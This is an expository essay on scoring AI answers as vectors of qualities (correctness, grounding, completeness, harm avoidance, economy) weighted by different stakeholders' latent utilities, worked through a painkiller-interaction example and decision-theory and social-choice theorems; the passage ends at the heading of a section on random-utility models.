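# Latent Utility and Vector-Valued Stakeholder Preferences in Scoring AI Answers

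## What it means to score an answer for someone

Evaluating an AI answer means judging how well it responds to a question. Developers do this to compare language models, to train them, and to choose which of several answers a product should display. Hospitals and other buyers do it before they let the public use a system. Most evaluations produce a single number, such as a percentage or a star rating. But an answer can be good in some ways and poor in others, and the people it affects weigh these qualities differently. A score that reflects the priorities of the hospital paying for a chatbot can therefore misjudge how good the answer is for the patient reading it.

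Decision analysis and economics supply two ideas for scoring an answer for someone. One is to give the answer a list of scores, called a vector, and postpone deciding how to add them up. The other is to treat the answer's value to a person as latent. This value drives her choices and ratings, but nobody can observe it directly, so researchers have to infer it from those choices and ratings, along with survey replies and other behaviour.

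### Five qualities

Correctness is whether the claims in an answer are true. Grounding is whether the sources the answer cites, or the system received, support those claims. Completeness is how fully the answer covers what the question requires. Harm avoidance is how little damage the answer is likely to do to the reader or anyone else. Economy is how little the answer costs.

This list has five qualities, which is enough to produce real conflicts but still few enough to work through by hand. No standards body set it. *From Performance to Purpose* (Levinson and Feldman, 2026) puts similar qualities under separate headings: accuracy and completeness under performance, links to supporting sources under interaction, cost under operations, and compliance with rules and safety standards under governance. It also includes timeliness, speed, privacy and many other qualities.

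Grounding needs the most care because ordinary speech confuses it with truth. A claim is grounded if the passage that the system supplied as its source supports it, whether or not the claim is true. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a test for this in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A passage P supports a claim s if an ordinary hearer would agree to the sentence "According to P, s". Their running example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage with his date of birth (February 1943) and the release date (November 1968) supports it, even though the hearer has to calculate his age. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge whether the claim is true, and they leave the quality of the source to other measures.

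An answer can be correct but cite the wrong source. Suppose it says that low-dose aspirin is safe to take with lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. This is standard advice, given in the NHS's *Taking lisinopril with other medicines and herbal supplements*. But suppose the answer instead cites Healthify's *NSAIDs and blood pressure medicines*, a page for patients in New Zealand. That page exempts low-dose aspirin only from a warning about heart attacks and strokes, and doesn't mention taking aspirin with lisinopril. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) treats this mismatch between a true claim and its citation as a "faithfulness gap" distinct from factual error.

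The opposite failure is a faithful summary of a wrong source. A system may retrieve a wellness blog whose author thinks ibuprofen is harmless with every blood-pressure tablet. The summary "According to the blog, ibuprofen is harmless" then passes the test. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) explains that a metric of this kind checks support from whatever the system chose to cite, so a naive system can score high while citing the wrong sources. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, therefore score a source's suitability separately from the summary's fidelity to it. A government health agency and a personal blog can both be summarised faithfully, but only the agency is a suitable source for a medical question.

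Completeness and harm avoidance conflict in a different way. Someone might ask how telephone fraudsters get past a bank's security questions. An answer with full scripts could be true, well sourced and thorough, but it would also serve as a manual for fraudsters, whose victims take no part in the conversation. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) describe a fundamental tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, and criticize developers for often settling it implicitly, through the mix of training data or vague human preferences.

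Terms vary from paper to paper, which causes confusion. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation "correct" if the cited document supports the statement, which is grounding in the sense above. It uses "faithfulness" for a different property, that the citation reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

### From qualities to value

Write x for the question and y for the answer. The quality vector is

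q(x, y) = (correctness, grounding, completeness, harm avoidance, economy),

with every entry between 0 and 1, and higher always better. A stakeholder s is a person or group whom the answer affects: the user, an expert, the operator who pays, or a third party such as the fraud victim. Each stakeholder has a value function f_s, a rule that turns the vector into how good the answer is for that stakeholder:

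V_s(x, y) = f_s(q(x, y)).

V_s is the latent utility. The rule f_s may be a weighted sum, which is the simplest way of merging a vector into one number (linear scalarisation), or it may set minimum standards, or take some less tidy form. What researchers actually hold is a proxy, an observed signal such as a rating or a click:

proxy = g(V_s(x, y)) + error.

The function g describes how value becomes a signal. On a five-star scale, for instance, it maps a whole range of values to the same star rating. The error term covers haste, mood and misreading, but also errors that many users share. Seo and colleagues note that users rarely check the pages behind citations. A patient who cares about grounding but cannot see it will overrate badly sourced answers, and so will everyone else in her position. Averaging ten thousand such ratings removes the errors from haste and mood but not this shared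 error.

The model rests on two assumptions. The first is that two answers with the same five scores are worth the same to s, so anything the scores leave out, such as tone, is counted as error. The second is that f_s describes one person in one situation, so a nurse on shift and the same nurse at home with a sick child are best treated as two stakeholders. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, make this explicit by using weights that depend on the user, the goal and the setting.

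Mondal and Bhardwaj use "utility" for a different quantity, the change in a person's capability that comes from using the system. This is also a vector, capability after minus capability before, on indicators such as decision quality or retention. By this measure, an excellent answer could have a utility near zero if the patient learned nothing from it that she could use next time, whereas V_s concerns the answer in front of her. Mondal and Bhardwaj also permit a weighted total, but only as a step in reporting, since "aggregation is itself a form of concealment".

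Proxies become dangerous when people optimise them. Mondal and Bhardwaj use the term "proxy displacement" for treating a convenient metric as the thing that matters. One of their examples is code-writing systems that score well on automated tests while nearly 40% of their solutions contain security flaws. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a person who gives an AI agent an incomplete proxy for her own utility function, and derives the conditions under which the resulting loss has no upper limit. This result is theoretical, and it applies more to proxies used as targets than to proxies used as evidence.

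### One question, three answers

A user asks whether a painkiller is safe with a blood-pressure drug. The answer depends on which drugs the user takes. The NHS tells patients on the blood-pressure drug lisinopril to inform their doctor if they take ibuprofen or similar anti-inflammatories. Healthify warns that combining an anti-inflammatory with a diuretic and either of two classes of blood-pressure drug, one of which includes lisinopril, can damage the kidneys. This combination is known as the "triple whammy". Healthify also says other blood-pressure drugs may be less harmful to the kidneys.

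Even the research needs careful wording. *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors*, a nationwide cohort study, reports that adding an anti-inflammatory to a renin-angiotensin system inhibitor and a diuretic was associated with about twice the rate of acute kidney injury (20.0 against 9.6 cases per 1,000 person-years), with only 54 cases in the three-drug group. *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy*, from Japan, compares the three drugs with a diuretic and an anti-inflammatory alone, and finds no significant difference. The findings are compatible because the first study's comparison pair leaves out the anti-inflammatory, while the second's leaves out the renin-angiotensin system inhibitor. A strict marker would lower the correctness score of an answer that ranks all three drugs as riskier than any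 two of them, because the second study doesn't support that ranking.

This example compares three hypothetical answers. A is long and thorough, but it has patchy citations and dosing detail that a worried reader could misapply. B is short, with advice to avoid ibuprofen until speaking to a pharmacist and a link to a good page. C is in between. The scores and weights below are invented.

| | Correctness | Grounding | Completeness | Harm avoidance | Economy | Value to clinician | Value to patient |
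|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Answer B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Answer C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Clinician's weights | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |
| Patient's weights | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | | |

The clinician wants a complete answer and can discard what does not apply. Her value for A is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.78, and she picks A. The patient agrees with her about every score in the table but puts most weight on not coming to harm, and so picks B.

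A telephone triage service uses a third kind of rule, accepting an answer only if every quality scores at least 0.5. A fails on economy and B on completeness, so C is the only answer the service can use, even though C is nobody's favourite and no set of non-negative weights would put it first. Under this rule, A's 0.9 for completeness cannot make up for its 0.3 for economy. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, guidance for UK government analysts, sets out a similar procedure, in which an option that misses a minimum standard is dropped before anyone discusses weights.

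Under the same guidance, analysts next check whether any option dominates another. One answer Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. Anyone who prefers more of each quality to less can then discard the dominated answer without settling on weights. None of the three answers here dominates another. A beats B on completeness but loses on grounding; C beats A on grounding but loses on correctness; B beats C on everything except completeness. The scores alone therefore can't rule out any of the three, and choosing among them requires a value function.

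### Weights need scales

A weight has no clear meaning until the scale it multiplies is fixed. The government guidance illustrates this with the choice of a family car. If every car under review is about equally safe, safety should carry little weight in the choice, even if it seems like the most important consideration. Analysts should therefore use "swing weights", which reflect how much the gap between the worst and best option matters.

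The three answers show the same effect. Correctness ranges only from 0.8 to 0.9, so the clinician's weight of 0.3 on it can change a total by at most 0.03, while her weight of 0.4 on completeness can change it by 0.20. Analysts commonly rescale each quality so that the worst answer gets 0 and the best gets 1. If an analyst does this but keeps the patient's weights the same, the patient's values become 0.30 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.28 for C. Second place moves from C to A, even though the patient's preferences haven't changed. To preserve her original trade-offs, the analyst would have to multiply each weight by the gap between the best and worst scores on that quality, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. This would reduce the weight on correctness from 0.2 to about 0.07. "Correctness counts for 20%" is therefore an incomplete description of someone's values without the range over which correctness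 varies.

Economy also may not belong in the sum at all. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* keeps cost out of both scoring and weighting, and has analysts compare benefit with cost at the end. Removing economy from the clinician's totals moves C ahead of B, 0.62 to 0.61. Treating cost as a fifth quality is convenient and makes sense for an operator who pays for every answer, but it is harder to defend for a patient who pays nothing.

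### A vector of qualities and a vector of people

The table contains two different vectors that people often confuse. In each row, the first five columns describe five qualities of one answer, and the last two give that answer's value to each of two people. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, a "commensurating function" combines several objectives into one number (scalarisation, as used above), and a "welfare function" combines the utilities of several jurors (aggregation).

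The two kinds of dominance need separate names because they can give different results. B does not dominate C on the qualities, but it does over these two people, since it is worth more than C to both the clinician (0.69 against 0.67) and the patient (0.84 against 0.69). The choice of which stakeholders to count therefore affects which answers are kept. A team that knew only the clinician's and patient's values would drop C, the one answer the triage service can accept.

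Aggregation also requires assuming that different people's values are on the same scale, which scalarisation for one person does not. The average of the two values favours B, at 0.765, over A, at 0.72, and a rule that uses only the less satisfied person's value also picks B. Both rules treat A's values of 0.78 for the clinician and 0.66 for the patient as amounts of the same thing, but Sorensen and colleagues concede that reported values may not share a scale. They also note that many philosophers think some values cannot be traded off at all, in which case even a single person's f_s may not exist as a number.

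One practical response is to keep the weights adjustable. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) studies models that an operator can adjust to weight objectives differently for different stakeholders, and examines when one model can satisfy two objectives jointly and when the objectives force a trade-off. With an adjustable model, the developer doesn't have to choose one set of weights for everybody, but somebody still has to find out what each stakeholder's weights are.

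### Where the scores come from

Somebody also has to decide that B scores 0.4 for completeness. Completeness is a contested concept, since the clinician expects a complete answer to cover every class of drug and the patient expects it to cover the two boxes on her kitchen table. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that evaluators should handle such concepts the way political scientists handle democracy or ideology. They distinguish four levels: the background concept, with all its competing meanings; the systematised concept, an explicit definition tied to observable things; the instrument; and the measurements it yields.

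For the painkiller question, pharmacists and patients might agree on ten points that a complete answer covers, and define completeness as the share of those points an answer includes. This step is systematisation, and it comes before any instrument exists. The instrument could be a set of trained pharmacists with an annotation guide, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores other models' output. The evaluators then apply the instrument to a sample of answers. B covers four of the ten points, so it gets 0.4.

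The last step is to check validity, the degree to which the scores capture what the evaluators meant to measure. Wallach and colleagues offer seven lenses for it. Content validity concerns whether the ten points are the right ones and whether they should count equally, since leaving out the kidney warning is worse than leaving out a brand name. Scores have convergent validity if they resemble those from an instrument that has already passed such checks, and discriminant validity if they differ from measurements of something else, such as length. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the scores. For example, rewarding completeness on this list will probably make answers longer. Validity in one setting does not carry over to another, so a checklist validated on questions from pharmacists needs fresh checks before anyone uses it on questions from patients.

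Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the vague concept to the instrument. This hides the disagreement in a scoring prompt that few outsiders can read, whereas a patient can argue about the ten points. Their position paper reasons from worked examples and reports no trial showing that evaluations built this way are better. The distinction between concept and instrument is still hard to do without, because the quality scores are also inferences, one layer below the latent utility. If the patient gives B two stars when the formula predicts 0.84, the stars alone can't show whether her weights are wrong, the weighted sum is the wrong form for f_s, or the pharmacists' list left out the one thing she wanted to know.

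## Theory: when one number can stand for an answer's value

Someone who objects to scoring an answer with one number may mean that a weighted sum with fixed weights ranks the wrong answers first, that no number can represent what an answer is worth even to one person, or that one number cannot serve several stakeholders at once. Economists and mathematicians have proved theorems that bear on all three objections. A good argument against weighted sums may not apply to other single-number scores.

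A theorem's conclusions are certain if its assumptions hold, but data are needed to check whether a real clinician or patient meets those assumptions.

### Why C never wins a weighted sum

In the painkiller example, A was the long answer with patchy citations, B the short and cautious one, and C the one in between. No answer dominates another, yet no set of non-negative weights puts C first. To see why, average the scores of A and B on each quality and compare the result with C:

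midpoint of A and B = (0.90, 0.75, 0.65, 0.75, 0.55)

C = (0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.70, 0.50)

The midpoint of A and B scores higher than C on every quality, by at least 0.05. Under any weighted sum, the midpoint's total is the average of A's and B's totals. So if the weights add up to 1, that average is at least 0.05 above C's total, and so is the larger of the two totals. C comes closest when a stakeholder puts half her weight on completeness and half on economy. Her totals are then 0.60 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.55 for C.

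The set of all undominated options is called the Pareto front. Optimisation researchers call an option on the front "supported" if some weighted sum puts it first. C is unsupported. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *Scalar reward is not enough* that unsupported options lie in concave regions of the front.

Developers still use weighted sums. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) describe linear scalarisation as the reference method for training language models on several objectives. Their system takes its weights from the prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"), and during training an adversary keeps shifting the weights towards those on which the model currently performs worst. On most of their tasks, which had up to three objectives, this produced the best range of trade-offs among the methods they compared. But the model still learns to maximise a weighted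 sum at every setting, so if A, B and C were the only possible answers, no setting would reward C above both A and B.

Scoring each answer by the lowest of its five qualities does put C first, with 0.5 for C, 0.4 for B and 0.3 for A. This rule still gives each answer a single number, so C is a counterexample only to weighted sums.

The minimum has faults too. Raising C's correctness from 0.8 to 1 does not change its minimum, because economy is still its lowest score. The minimum also depends heavily on the scales. If an analyst rescales the qualities as in the previous section, all three answers tie at zero, because each is the worst on at least one quality.

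### When qualities can be added

The proof about C relies on the sum being linear in the raw scores. An additive score can be more flexible than that:

V = v₁(correctness) + v₂(grounding) + v₃(completeness) + v₄(harm avoidance) + v₅(economy)

Each v is an increasing function of one quality and may be nonlinear. For example, if a stakeholder has sharply diminishing returns, so that points up to 0.5 count in full and points above 0.5 count only a tenth as much, C ranks first, even though the score is still a sum.

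| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's weighted sum | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Patient's weighted sum | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Lowest of the five scores | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Product of the five scores | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Sum with diminishing returns | 2.40 | 2.55 | 2.58 |

Non-linearity alone doesn't rescue C, as the product shows. What matters is whether the rule matches the stakeholder's own trade-offs.

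Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the conditions for an additive score in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a standard text in decision analysis. The main one is mutual preferential independence, which means that when answers differ only in some group of qualities, the stakeholder's ranking of them doesn't depend on the levels at which the other qualities are fixed. If this holds for every group, at least three qualities matter to her, and her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, then some additive score represents them. With only two qualities, she must meet a further condition. A plain weighted sum also requires that an extra 0.1 on a quality be worth the same everywhere on the scale.

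AI answers can easily violate the independence condition. The patient may gladly give up some economy for a more complete answer when correctness is 0.9, but none when it is 0.1, because the added content would be mostly wrong advice. Her trade-off between completeness and economy therefore depends on correctness, and no additive score can represent it over the whole range. Setting a minimum standard for correctness first can often fix this, since the trade-offs may be stable among the answers that pass.

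Comparing systems requires a stricter condition, because a system gives good answers on some occasions and bad ones on others. Keeney and Raiffa call this condition additive independence. A stakeholder meets it if her preference between two systems depends only on how each quality varies on its own, not on which qualities occur together.

Suppose two systems each average 0.5 on correctness and 0.5 on grounding. Half of the first system's answers are correct and well cited, and the other half are neither. Half of the second system's answers are correct but have useless citations, and the other half faithfully summarise sources that are wrong. An additive score ranks the systems equally. A clinician who checks citations should prefer the first, because her check removes exactly the wrong answers, while with the second it would make her reject the correct ones. She can't tell the systems apart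 using a benchmark that publishes only one average per quality.

Keeney and Raiffa also give a weaker condition, mutual utility independence: her attitude to gambles on any group of qualities does not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. The score can then include products of qualities as well as sums, so it can give extra credit to an answer that is both correct and grounded.

### What a single number assumes about one person

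Additivity concerns how the five qualities combine. A more basic question is whether a single number can represent a stakeholder's preferences at all. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gave the classic answer for preferences over lotteries. This setting suits language models well because a model that samples its words may give A to one user and B to the next, so a stakeholder who judges the system is judging a lottery over answers.

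Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate the four axioms. For lotteries L, M and N:

- Completeness: she finds L at least as good as M, or M at least as good as L, or both.
- Transitivity: if she finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then she finds L at least as good as N.
- Independence: she finds L at least as good as M exactly when she finds a mixture of L and N at least as good as a mixture of M and N in the same proportions.
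- Continuity: if she ranks L above M and M above N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to her as M.

A stakeholder satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u over answers such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. u need not be a weighted sum of the qualities. For example, a stakeholder satisfies the axioms if she values each answer by its lowest score across the qualities and each system by the average of those values.

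An ordinary budget rule violates independence. Suppose an operator wants the most complete answers available, provided that economy averages at least 0.5. A alone has an economy of 0.3, which breaks the budget, so the operator prefers C to A. Now suppose A and C are each mixed half and half with B. A with B averages 0.65 on completeness and 0.55 on economy, while C with B averages 0.50 and 0.65. Both mixtures meet the budget, so the operator now prefers the more complete one, which contains A, reversing the original preference.

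The same operator's preferences also violate continuity. She ranks C above B and B above A. C is exactly at the budget limit, so any mixture of C and A exceeds it, however small A's share, and no mixture is exactly as good to her as B. Bowling and colleagues construct similar failures for constrained problems in general, where an agent maximises one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit.

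*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, explains why folding the budget into the score by giving economy a weight fails even with the best possible weight. In the operator's case, the best policy is to give A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, which averages 0.70 on completeness and exactly 0.5 on economy. With the best weight, the score is completeness plus economy, and A, B and every mixture of the two get 1.2. The policy "always give A", which breaks the budget, therefore scores as high as the best policy.

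Szepesvári also observes that it is hard to persuade people to accept randomisation where they expect accountability and reproducible results. An operator who refuses to randomise must choose one answer, and C is the best one within budget.

With a rule like the minimum, it also matters whether the evaluator averages before or after applying the rule. A system that tosses a coin between A and B has average scores equal to their midpoint, whose lowest score is 0.55, which beats C's 0.5. If the evaluator instead takes the minimum of each answer and then averages, the system gets 0.35 and loses to C. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, call the first result the "scalarised expected return" and the second the "expected scalarised return". The two are equal for a weighted sum. Scoring each answer before averaging is better for the patient, who reads one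 answer and never sees the midpoint. An operator concerned with a yearly bill may reasonably average first.

### When a stakeholder has no preference

Completeness is the axiom that an evaluator who treats value as a vector is most likely to reject. It allows the evaluator to be indifferent between two options but not to find them incomparable. Bowling and colleagues illustrate the difference with an apple and a banana, which may be equally satisfying, and the virtues of justice and mercy, which may not be comparable.

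A small improvement can separate the two cases. Suppose a nurse cannot choose between A and B, and A then becomes slightly cheaper. If she was indifferent before, she should now prefer A, so if she still can't choose, she was not indifferent.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that a person might be unable to compare some alternatives. They thought this would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but did not develop it. Robert Aumann took up the idea in 1962 in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He looked for a single function u such that whenever a person prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has the higher expected u. A higher expected u does not always mean that she prefers that lottery, because u also ranks pairs that she leaves unranked.

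Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved a theorem that keeps those gaps. Suppose the possible outcomes form a compact set, as scores between 0 and 1 do, and her preferences are reflexive and transitive and satisfy independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. Then there is a set of utility functions U such that

she finds L at least as good as M if and only if the expected value of u is at least as high under L as under M, for every u in U.

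One answer is preferred to another only when every function in U ranks them the same way. Suppose the nurse is undecided between the clinician's weights and the patient's. Both sets of weights put B above C, so she prefers B to C. The clinician's weights put A above B and C, while the patient's put A below both, so she has no preference between A and either of the others.

Adding every compromise between the two sets of weights to her committee would change nothing, because whenever the two sets agree, every compromise between them agrees too. This is a simple case of the uniqueness result in the same paper. An evaluator therefore only needs to ask a stakeholder for the most extreme weights they consider reasonable.

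A single number can still guide the nurse's choice. The average of the clinician's and the patient's values puts B first, and she prefers no other answer to B. But the average also puts A above C, by 0.72 to 0.68, although she is undecided between them. Manolo (2002), a working paper with the same title and theorem, identifies the main drawback of Aumann's approach as the inability to recover the original preferences from the single function. If an evaluator publishes only the averages, readers can't tell that the nurse was undecided.

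Statisticians can also work in the opposite direction and infer a partial ranking from data. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) gives every item a hidden vector of utilities and ranks one item above another only if it is higher on every entry. The simplest version of the model treats each submitted ranking as a random choice among the complete rankings that respect this partial order. If the hidden entries are the clinician's and the patient's values, the only fixed relation is that B ranks above C, so raters would submit A-B-C, B-A-C and B-C-A equally often.

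The standard Plackett–Luce model cannot produce this pattern from a single hidden utility per item. In that model, each item has one strength, and a rater is more likely to choose stronger items first. A finishes above B in one list out of three, which would make B twice as strong as A. A finishes above C in two lists out of three, which would make A twice as strong as C. B would then be four times as strong as C, and C should finish above B one time in five, but it never does in these lists. With only one entry per item, the partial-order model reduces to Plackett–Luce, so an analyst can fit both and compare them.

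Li and colleagues extend the model to groups of raters who share some preferences, and report better predictions than existing methods on synthetic and real data, including pairwise judgements of sounds. They say it is often unrealistic to assume that raters never contradict the hidden order, and they provide versions that allow for noise. A further limit for scoring answers is that the entries have no labels. A good fit with two entries would suggest that people rank on more than one consideration, but it wouldn't show whether those considerations were, say, completeness and harm avoidance.

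### Strict priorities

A stakeholder may compare every pair of answers and still have preferences that no single numerical score can represent. Suppose a regulator always prefers the answer with better harm avoidance, however small the difference, and looks at completeness only to break ties. This is called a lexicographic ordering because it works like alphabetical order. In 1954 Gerard Debreu showed that no real-valued function can represent such an ordering when the qualities vary continuously. Vamplew and colleagues cite this limitation in arguing against scalar rewards.

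Suppose a function u did represent the regulator's ranking. At each level of harm avoidance, u is higher for a fully complete answer than for an empty one, so the values of u at that level span an interval. Intervals for different levels can't overlap, because any answer with better harm avoidance must have a higher u than any answer with worse. Each interval contains a fraction, so every level of harm avoidance would have a fraction of its own. But the levels are the real numbers between 0 and 1, and there are more of those than there are fractions, so no such u exists.

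The theorem is correct but matters little in practice for a leaderboard, because real scores come in steps. When evaluators grade each quality to two decimal places, every quality has 101 possible levels. If h and c are the harm avoidance and completeness scores in hundredths, the weighted sum 101h + c reproduces the regulator's ranking exactly. Five qualities in strict order of priority need a single number with about 10.5 billion possible values, which any computer can store.

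The practical difficulty with a strict priority is measurement error. A gap of 0.01 in harm avoidance overrides any difference in completeness, so if two pharmacists marking the same answer typically differ by 0.05, their disagreement will decide most close comparisons. A regulator could avoid this by setting a minimum standard for harm avoidance or by treating small differences as ties. Such ties can break transitivity, however, because A may tie with B and B with C while A and C differ by enough to count.

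### One score for several stakeholders

Even if each stakeholder has a well-behaved value function, a leaderboard still has to combine them. Two famous theorems in economics address this problem, one encouraging and one discouraging, and they assume different information about preferences.

John Harsanyi published an encouraging result in 1955. He assumed that everyone accepts the same probabilities, that the individuals' and the group's preferences over lotteries all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. If the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever some individuals do and nobody has the opposite preference, the weights can all be positive.

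Harsanyi's sum adds up people's utilities, but each person's utility need not be a weighted sum of an answer's qualities. The clinician and the patient can keep their weighted sums while the telephone triage service from the previous section values an answer by its lowest score. With equal weights on the three, the totals are 1.74 for A, 1.93 for B and 1.86 for C, so B wins. If the service's weight is more than 1.7 times that of each of the others, C wins. A score that is linear over people can therefore select an answer that no weighted sum of the qualities would.

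Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Because a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility has no natural unit, anyone can double the clinician's numbers and halve her weight without changing the result. Averaging star ratings for a leaderboard implicitly fixes how people's scales compare. It also treats a star rating as a utility in Harsanyi's sense, which his theorem does not establish.

Critics have also questioned whether a group should satisfy the independence axiom. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a weighted sum doesn't account for whether people are chosen fairly. If two patients have an equal claim to the only appointment with a pharmacist, a sum with equal weights ranks a coin toss no higher than giving the appointment to the first patient. Many people think the coin toss is better, which gives them a reason to reject Harsanyi's conclusion, because independence implies that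 a lottery between two equally good outcomes is no better than either.

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), uses less information, because each stakeholder only ranks the answers and doesn't indicate how strongly she prefers one to another. Arrow considered rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings into one complete and transitive group ranking. He required that the group rank one answer above another whenever everyone does, and that the group's ranking of two answers depend only on how individuals rank those two. With at least three answers and a finite number of stakeholders, the only rules that meet these conditions make one stakeholder a dictator, meaning that the group ranking always follows her strict preferences.

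Majority voting can produce a cycle of preferences. The clinician ranks A above B above C, and the patient ranks B above C above A. Suppose the triage service ranks C first, then A above B because staff can shorten a long answer more easily than they can extend a short one. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

A leaderboard can avoid the circle by averaging ranks, but this violates the last of Arrow's conditions. All three answers tie with an average rank of 2. Removing C puts A ahead of B, and removing A instead puts B ahead of C. Similarly, if a leaderboard averages each model's rank across several benchmarks, with the benchmarks in place of voters, adding a new model can swap the order of two others whose results haven't changed.

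Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must handle every conceivable set of rankings. A particular population of users may never produce a circle, so their combined ranking need not be arbitrary. In the example as first given, the triage service ranked answers by their lowest score and preferred B to A, and B beat both of the others by a majority. The theorem also does not apply to rules that use comparable amounts of value, such as Harsanyi's. These rules depend on comparing the clinician's gain with the patient's loss. Knowing how strongly each person feels is not enough, because Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains if each person's utilities have a meaningful scale but nobody can compare the scales.

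### The dispute over scalar reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, have argued over similar questions. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward, which they define as a scalar, a single number at each step. Their best example is AlphaZero, a program whose only signal in Go was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of the game. It learned opening sequences and when to play safe without a separate objective for either. They write that a scalar can also handle conflicting goals, by representing "weighted combinations of objectives".

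Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted combinations miss unsupported options and that strict priorities have no scalar form. They also reject the claim that scalar reward is the general case, because a single number is a vector of length one. Much of their paper is about safety. They warn that maximising one objective without restriction is dangerous, and that engineers are unlikely to specify the right reward at the first attempt.

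The theorems above weaken part of this case. Unsupported options are a problem for weighted sums but not for the minimum, and strict priorities are a problem only on a continuous scale. In their later post, Vamplew and colleagues grant that a non-linear scalar can fix the problem with weighted sums, but argue that it makes learning harder. If the objective includes a threshold, the designer cannot calculate the reward until the episode ends, so the agent gets little guidance during the episode. The agent may also need to track how much of each objective it has collected so far, in which case it is already using the vector.

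Silver and colleagues' argument also has narrower implications for scoring answers than their paper's title suggests. They remark that a suitably chosen reward can, in principle, induce any behaviour, but a designer must first know which behaviour she wants. Their hypothesis concerns the abilities an agent develops while pursuing a reward. Even if it is true, it doesn't help the designer decide how much completeness a patient would give up for safety.

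A fixed score per answer also can't capture some goals. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that certain goals cannot be expressed with a stationary reward, one that always attaches the same number to an action in a given state. These goals depend on how often the agent does each thing overall. An operator who wants varied explanations across thousands of users has such a goal, because the value of one more analogy depends on how many users have already been given one.

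The strongest reply in favour of scalars is that somebody has to choose. A triage service that can display only one answer has to settle all the trade-offs when it picks that answer. Suppose it can choose from every possible shortlist, and never picks A over B from one shortlist and B over A from another. Then it acts as if it had a single complete ranking, and any ranking of a finite number of answers can be written as numbers. Bowling and colleagues make the related point that vector rewards can express more than scalar rewards, but only by violating at least one of the axioms in their paper.

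A person who refuses to rank some answers may also end up with a worse one. Suppose the nurse has the cheaper version of A. She has no preference between it and B, so she accepts a swap. She also has no preference between B and the original A, so she swaps again and ends up with a worse answer than she started with. She can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an answer she has already given up. But her choices then depend on what she held before, and no single ranking of the answers describes them.

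This reply shows that a number can describe a consistent chooser, but not that she had the number beforehand or that an evaluator can write it down. If the nurse picks B once, countless scoring rules fit her choice, and they score A and C differently. The need to choose also doesn't determine when to merge the qualities. In the method Vamplew and colleagues recommend, the agent also computes a single number, using the vector and a utility function when it acts. They accept that this generally takes more computation than learning from a scalar, but it lets the agent adapt when the utility function changes.

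Evaluators can make the same exchange with little effort. The clinician's score for B and the patient's score for C are both 0.69, and nobody could reconstruct either answer's five qualities from that number. A hospital that keeps the vectors can recompute every score in seconds if it learns that its patients care more about grounding than it had assumed. If it kept only the scores, its pharmacists would have to mark all the answers again.

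## Theory: what ratings and comparisons reveal about hidden values

A hospital with stored quality vectors can rescore every answer once it knows how its patients weigh the qualities, but patients rarely state their weights. They give a star rating or pick the better of two answers, and the hospital has to infer the weights from those responses. Economists make this kind of inference with random-utility models. AI developers use the simplest of these models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models. They fit a reward model, which scores each answer, to people's choices between answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

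### From utility to choice

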